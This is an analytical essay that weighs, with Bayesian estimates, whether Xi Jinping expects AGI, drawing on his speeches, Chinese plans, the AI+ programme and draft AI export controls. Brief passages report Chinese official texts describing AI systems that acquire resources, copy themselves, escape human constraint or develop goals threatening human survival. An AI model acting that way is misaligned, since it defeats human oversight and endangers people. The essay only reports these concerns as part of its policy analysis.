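But Xi had other reasons to ask. The conference's theme was "intelligent partners", speech-writers like a striking opening, and China wanted to look serious about AI safety. If these reasons raise the second figure from 0.25 to 0.4, the calculation becomes (0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4), or 0.10 ÷ 0.42, which is about 24 percent. The question then raises the reader's estimate by only four points. This can happen even if Xi was sincere, as long as he had a second reason for using the phrase.

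The table applies the same method to nine features of the record. The starting probabilities are 20 percent for the AGI hypothesis, 50 percent for a general-purpose technology, and 30 percent for no settled view. The last column shows what the probability of the AGI hypothesis would become based on each feature alone.

| Feature of the record | Likelihood if he expects a general-purpose technology | Likelihood if he expects AGI by 2035 | Likelihood if he has no settled view | AGI hypothesis afterwards |
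|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with steam, electricity and the internet | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 15% |
| "When machines begin to think" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 24% |
| Measures against loss of control | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 27% |
| AI always under human control | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% |
| AI as a "trusted tool" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 17% |
| Winning an advantage in AI (to the Politburo) | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 26% |
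| Not a "game of the rich countries" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 5,000 training places as a main promise | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 17% |
| No mention of AGI, superintelligence or a date for either | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 18% |

The phrase about loss of control raises the estimate most because it presupposes systems that can act on their own, and because Xi had not said it about AI before. He could still plausibly have said it under the other hypotheses, since Chinese regulators had already written it into their safety framework. A leader would be more likely to express a wish for an advantage if he thought that whoever built AGI first would gain a decisive lead. But governments talk the same way about chips and electric cars, so the estimated probability that he would express it without that belief is 0.5.

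Multiplying through all nine rows as if they were separate pieces of evidence gives 21 percent for the AGI hypothesis, 48 percent for the general-purpose hypothesis and 31 percent for no settled view, almost the same as the probabilities the reader started with. If the reader rejects the diplomatic explanation of "begin to think" and returns to 0.25 for that row, the AGI hypothesis rises to 30 percent, so the result depends a good deal on how one interprets a single line.

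The rows are not independent evidence, because the same staff drafted many of the texts and officials repeat set phrases on purpose. In October 2018, April 2025 and January 2026, Xi spoke to officials about gaining the initiative or an advantage. Counting those as three independent pieces of evidence would raise the probability of the AGI hypothesis from 20 to 41 percent because of one repeated phrase.

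Different numbers would change the results, but most of the ratios would stay close to one, because a competent drafter would write much the same speech for a leader with any of the three beliefs. Analysts who disagree about Xi's expectations therefore probably disagree mainly about China's plans, laboratories and politics, and much less about his words.

### A strategy of adoption

Kristy Loke made the best case for the general-purpose hypothesis in DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 Politburo session. She traced China's preference for adoption over a race towards "elusive" AGI to the "Four Orientations", a principle Xi introduced in 2020, under which economic transformation and value creation should guide research. She also found that Xi had kept his existing strategy, in which the state provides strong support and companies make the breakthroughs, after the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese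 company whose models had surprised the world a few months earlier. That success was the event most likely to persuade him to bet on a race to AGI, because it showed that a Chinese start-up could compete in one.

State media interpreted the Shanghai speech for a Chinese audience in a way that fits Loke's reading. CCTV's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), published five days after the speech, pairs Xi's four questions with metaphors from the same speech. It answers the question about machines that begin to think, the line in the speech that sounds most like AGI, by describing AI as a "new engine" of growth and an "accelerator" whose role is to upgrade the whole economy, not to replace people.

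Xi's warning of "new historical injustices" also suggests that he sees AI as the next in a series of technological revolutions. In CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of ‘new historical injustice’ in AI* (2026), analysts connected the warning with a story that Chinese leaders have long told at home, about how China suffered for falling behind in earlier ones.

At a July 2025 conference on urban policy, Xi complained that new projects always involved the same few industries, such as AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles, and asked whether every province should be developing in these directions (Fu 2025, *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*). He was criticising officials rather than courting foreign partners, so the remark is better evidence of what he expects from AI than most of what he says abroad. He treated AI like electric cars, as an industry that local governments overbuild. But a leader who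 expected AGI would also have reason to object to thirty provinces each building a mediocre data centre, because he would want the chips in a few good laboratories.

The main weakness of Loke's reading is that a country's strategy doesn't show what its leader expects. A country short of advanced chips would do well to concentrate on using AI even if its leader thought AGI was ten years away, because it would be unlikely to build AGI first.

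"General-purpose technology" also covers a very wide range of expectations. In her introduction to Di Dongsheng in *China's AI Strategy*, Rebecca Arcesati writes that the Chinese leadership takes a pragmatic approach focused on particular uses, but that Xi has a "messianic" belief that AI can fix all the country's problems. Di, a professor at Renmin University who often talks with officials, compares American AI to a Daoist seeking immortality and Chinese AI to an experienced craftsman. He doubts that a sudden leap to superintelligence will ever come, but he thinks that AI, unlike earlier machines, will destroy jobs without creating many new ones, until having a job becomes a privilege. If Xi holds a view like Di's, he expects a much greater upheaval than electrification caused, but not AGI.

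The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024) describes Xi as hoping that AI will let the army skip stages of development and gain an overwhelming edge. That hope also doesn't necessarily imply that he expects AI able to do most intellectual work, since an army could gain a great deal from AI that guides drones and sorts intelligence.

### AGI in China's plans

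The evidence that Xi expects AGI comes more from government plans than from his speeches. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, a Jamestown Foundation brief, Johnson (2025) argues that AGI has moved since 2017 from a distant research goal to an explicit policy aim. The State Council's 2017 AI plan lists "general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research topics. In October 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI and seek disruptive breakthroughs. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two ministries backed a new institute for general AI under Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision expert who had returned from the United States. The city promised in 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai launched a programme with AGI in its title in April 2025.

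Johnson's most important argument, which answers Loke directly, is that the Party sees frontier research and adoption across the economy as parts of one strategy. Adoption funds the research and gives the Party something to show the public, while the research keeps China from depending on foreign models. If that is right, Xi's constant talk of factories and hospitals is not evidence against his believing in AGI.

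Johnson's case is weaker on vocabulary. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and officials use it more loosely than American laboratories do. Johnson cites a December 2023 competition in Inner Mongolia for innovative applications of "general artificial intelligence", which drew over 120 companies. Nobody had AI that could do most intellectual work in 2023, so the organisers must have meant something like the models behind chatbots. He also treats a June 2025 meeting of the industry ministry as a turning point for AGI, but the ministry was contrasting "general large models", meaning those not built for a single industry, with "industry-specific" ones.

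Johnson is also inconsistent about the early years. He quotes the 2017 plan as naming general AI, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the term. He concedes that Xi did not use it in October 2018, and reads the April 2025 readout as a "tacit endorsement". The local programmes are good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want AGI, or at least want subsidies for work labelled AGI, but they are much weaker evidence of what Xi expects.

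Johanna Costigan argued in DigiChina's forum that outsiders were wrong to assume the Party would forbid a superhuman intelligence it couldn't control. She thought Beijing was more likely to promote such systems and look for new ways to govern them. But a government can allow research into something it doesn't expect to work, so her argument doesn't show that Xi expects superhuman AI. Paul Triolo said in the same forum that Chinese leaders increasingly believed the United States was racing towards AGI, but Xi could prepare for a rival who believes in AGI without believing in it himself.

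The people who build China's models do expect a great deal from AI. Johnson quotes Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but had the impression that Chinese companies were coming to believe in AGI and not in superintelligence. Xi has probably heard such views, since the Carnegie Endowment reports that the Party has invited leading AI entrepreneurs to high-level meetings. But company founders have reason to make forecasts that impress investors, and Chinese officials have heard confident forecasts from entrepreneurs in many industries.

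### Is Xi an AI "doomer"?

What Xi says about AI's risks could be a better guide to his expectations than what he says about growth, because a leader has less reason to exaggerate dangers. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) used "doomer" for someone who believes that unchecked AI threatens humanity's existence, and found signs that Xi took such people seriously. Henry Kissinger had warned him of catastrophic risks from AI in Beijing in July 2023. In June 2024 Xi wrote to praise the work of the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, who said the next month that AI posed a greater existential risk than nuclear or biological weapons.

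That July the Party's Central Committee held its "third plenum", a meeting that usually sets long-term economic policy. In its official report, the committee listed AI risks alongside biohazards and natural disasters and called for AI safety monitoring for the first time. The study guide for officials, which Xi reportedly edited himself, describes AI as determining "the fate of all mankind".

That last phrase is bolder than anything in his speeches abroad. If he did edit the guide, he at least left the phrase in. But The Economist gave no source for the claim that he edited it, and Party study guides use grand phrases freely. The letter to Yao came before his remark about existential risk. The plenum's report listed AI among the hazards that emergency services deal with, which could mean that leaders feared AI would escape human control or only that they wanted someone ready to respond.

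The magazine also reported evidence against its suggestion. Most of China's security officials saw falling behind America as the bigger risk, and a planned national AI law had dropped off the agenda because ministries disagreed. Even so, it said the plenum might lead to new restrictions on AI research. Two years later, Xiaomeng Lu wrote in DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech that China still placed only modest requirements on developers of general models. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024), published the same month as the Economist article, concluded that safety had risen on Beijing's list of priorities but remained linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

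When Xi spoke of "unprecedented" risks at a session in April 2025, Scott Singer called it his most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and expected new regulation soon. Singer still described China's safety movement as a minority in technology policy, though one gaining influence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI thought it plausible that the session had covered the most advanced risks, because Chinese standards bodies and security experts increasingly referred to them, but they had no confirmation. Their caution is sensible, because "unprecedented" risks could include voice-cloning fraud on a scale police have never faced.

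A more basic objection is that the control Xi has in mind may be the Party's own. In *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, an introduction to an article by China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, Halter (2026) argues that the Party worries mainly about AI's effect on its political control. In September 2026, when the heads of leading American laboratories were calling for slower research, China's leaders and technology bosses stayed quiet. If Halter is right, Xi could be very worried about AI while expecting nothing more capable than widely used, persuasive chatbots.

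Censorship probably explains much of the older language about "controllable" AI, but less of the newer language. In the official framework that introduced the strongest version of "loss of control", the danger is a system that acquires resources and copies itself, which is hard to read as a concern about censorship.

### What silence proves

Helen Toner noticed that the April 2025 readout mentions neither AGI nor large language models. She thought the choice of lecturer, an older specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition, suggested that the leadership wasn't especially interested in these developments. But she also pointed out that regulators had been writing standards for generative AI, so the leadership clearly knew about it.

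That qualification limits what we can infer from the silence on AGI. Xi's drafters left out large language models when hundreds of millions of people were using them, so they could just as easily have left out a technology that Xi merely expected.

The subject isn't taboo in China, so Xi's silence about it is stronger evidence than it would be if nobody could raise it. At a meeting on 28 April 2023, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to the development of 通用人工智能, an ambiguous term. In January 2026 *People's Daily* published a conversation between one of its commentators and the AI researcher Zeng Yi, with a headline about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence.

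That August, after the Shanghai speech, a Party journal in Jiangsu province published answers to Xi's four questions. Tang Shiqi, dean of international studies at Peking University, answered the one about thinking machines. He wrote that AI had already surpassed the strongest human brain in logical reasoning, and asked whether people could avoid handing over their position as masters of the world. He thought machines were certain to take over ordinary mental work. He argued that people still had intuition, morality and feeling, but left open whether AI would always lag behind in those.

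The most striking text is Qing Yuan's article in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theory journal, published on 16 November 2026. Qing Yuan describes AI as a technology that improves itself and whose limits are hard to predict with traditional tests. He or she writes that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint, and that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The term usually means that AI systems improve themselves faster and faster until they far exceed people.

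Two days later, Xi told business leaders in Shenzhen about robots entering farms and factories, and did not mention any risks from AI.

It is unclear how much of Qing Yuan's view Xi shares. Matt Sheehan, whom jacquesthibs cites, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The article quotes Xi repeatedly, but the sentence about human survival is not a quotation from him. Qing Yuan also doesn't ask anyone to slow down, and some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 loosely, to mean a burst of intelligence. *Qiushi*'s editors would hardly print a view they knew Xi rejected, but they might well print one he had not adopted. Eleven days later the *Qiushi* website repeated the warning word for word in a shorter piece, so its inclusion wasn't a mistake.

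Xi's drafters could have used these terms and chose not to, so his silence is a little more informative than it would be if the terms were taboo. It is still weak evidence, because a leader who expected AGI would have good reasons not to say so in front of foreigners. The table above gives such a leader a 0.8 chance of saying nothing, which lowers the probability of the AGI hypothesis from 20 percent to 18 percent. For a reader who thinks that chance is 0.5, the probability falls to 12 percent.

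A foreign leader raised the subject directly with Xi once in 2026. On 24 September, before their summit in Washington, President Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence" would be a big topic of discussion, according to The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). Trump had recently begun to use the word as a new name for AI in general, so he may not have meant machines that far exceed people. CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term, a polite response that committed China to nothing.

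After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little. Xi may be franker in these conversations than in his speeches, but outsiders know of them mainly through American accounts, which cover what the two sides agreed rather than what Xi expects of AI.

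### The case that he has no settled view

The official position is now that nobody knows AI's future. On 27 November 2026 the *Qiushi* website published a companion piece on what governments should do about AI. It states that AI, unlike any existing technology, improves itself rapidly and that its prospects are "highly uncertain", so governments have no mature experience to copy. It recommends flexible rules, room for companies to experiment, and safety "red lines" that nobody may cross. If Xi agrees, he has no forecast to reveal, which would be consistent with his speeches.

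This fits Xi's speech in Shanghai, where he asked how to get along with thinking machines and then called AI a tool, without explaining how it can be both. Xinhua's commentary on the speech repeats both phrases and doesn't explain this either. The disagreement among his advisers fits too. Yao fears for the human race, but Sun Weimin, the chief engineer of the internet regulator, said in 2025 that large models were overhyped and still some way from being real production tools, as Fu reports. Xi would have heard both opinions from people he has reason to trust.

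The changes in Xi's tone could also reflect how confident China's leaders felt, rather than what he expected from AI. The Carnegie Endowment found that Chinese AI policy changes with the leadership's confidence. Leaders loosen the rules and use technology to drive growth when they feel that China is behind, as they did after ChatGPT appeared, and tighten control when they feel strong, as they did between 2020 and 2022. Xi first spoke of "unprecedented" risks three months after DeepSeek had restored that confidence. He may have come to expect more dangerous AI, or he may only have felt that China was now strong enough to turn its attention to the risks.

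Almost any mixture of statements would fit this hypothesis, so it is hard to disprove. The table shows this, since the figures for no settled view mostly lie between those for the other two or match the general-purpose ones. A leader who has chaired two study sessions on AI, heard Kissinger's warning and discussed the subject with two American presidents has very likely formed some opinion. But he may not have a timetable. He could believe that AI will be enormously important and that machines might one day escape control, and still have no idea whether to expect this in 2030 or 2060.

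### The AI Plus plan and the export controls

Actions are better evidence than words when they require giving up money or influence. The largest is the "AI+" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025. According to Johnson, it covers science, industry, consumption, government and international cooperation. The State Council tells researchers to build large models for science and companies to reorganise themselves around AI, and it describes a "symbiosis" of people and machines in the running of society. Johnson considers the plan the point at which AGI became a national benchmark.

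The targets support Loke more than Johnson. They call for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to adopt new intelligent devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035 China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". These targets measure how many people use AI, not how capable it becomes, and a government could meet the first two with the agents that already exist. Planners who expected machines to do most intellectual work by 2035 would have had reason to plan for how the people who now do that work would support themselves. Still, ministries write such plans around things they can count, so they might have left out AGI even if they expected it.

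How China handles its best models is a sharper test of what Xi expects, because he has repeatedly told foreigners that he favours openness. A leader who thought that the next few models might be decisive weapons, or might escape control, would want to keep them at home. *China's Mythos Moment*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk the day after the Shanghai speech, asked what Beijing would do once a Chinese laboratory matched Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability. In it, Jordan Schneider suspected that Xi's words on openness were meant for foreign audiences. He compared them with Xi's 2017 speech at Davos, where Xi promised to defend free trade and then, by Schneider's account, soon began using economic pressure against South Korea, Japan and Australia.

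Schneider gave a 65 percent chance to a staged release, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first, and 15 percent to the state keeping the model for itself. His colleague Irene Zhang thought secrecy was the most likely outcome, at 45 percent. She noted that China had kept its nuclear and satellite programme highly classified in its early years, and that an AI model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory. Her argument makes it hard to infer Xi's beliefs from his conduct, because a leader with a secret AGI project would also keep making friendly speeches about open source. Another contributor gave more weight to the company Moonshot's release that same week of Kimi K3, a powerful open model, apparently without close official scrutiny.

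Chinese officials were already discussing limits on AI exports when Xi spoke. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry had been leading closed-door talks since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report of 21 July, four days after Xi's speech, that the talks were continuing.

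The ministry published a draft on 16 October 2026. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them related to models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including open-source releases, and gives open-source exports a simpler licence. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) reports that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

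The draft contradicts Xi's talk of openness less than the summer's reports had suggested. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and listed preventing misuse as one of its aims. Much of the draft looks like ordinary industrial policy, since China also restricts exports of rare-earth processing technology, and few people would read that as a sign of fear. A government that expected dangerous models very soon would probably not have eased the rules for open-source releases, which cannot be recalled. The exemption is therefore modest evidence against the AGI hypothesis, and better evidence than any of the speeches, because officials could have chosen the stricter option.

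But it is only a draft, and the models it would govern are some months behind the best American ones. The exemption will be a harder test when a Chinese laboratory has a model that the security services would like to keep from being released. If China closed such a model, it would lose users, influence and some of its credit with developing countries, and Xi would be accepting those losses because of what he thought the model could do.
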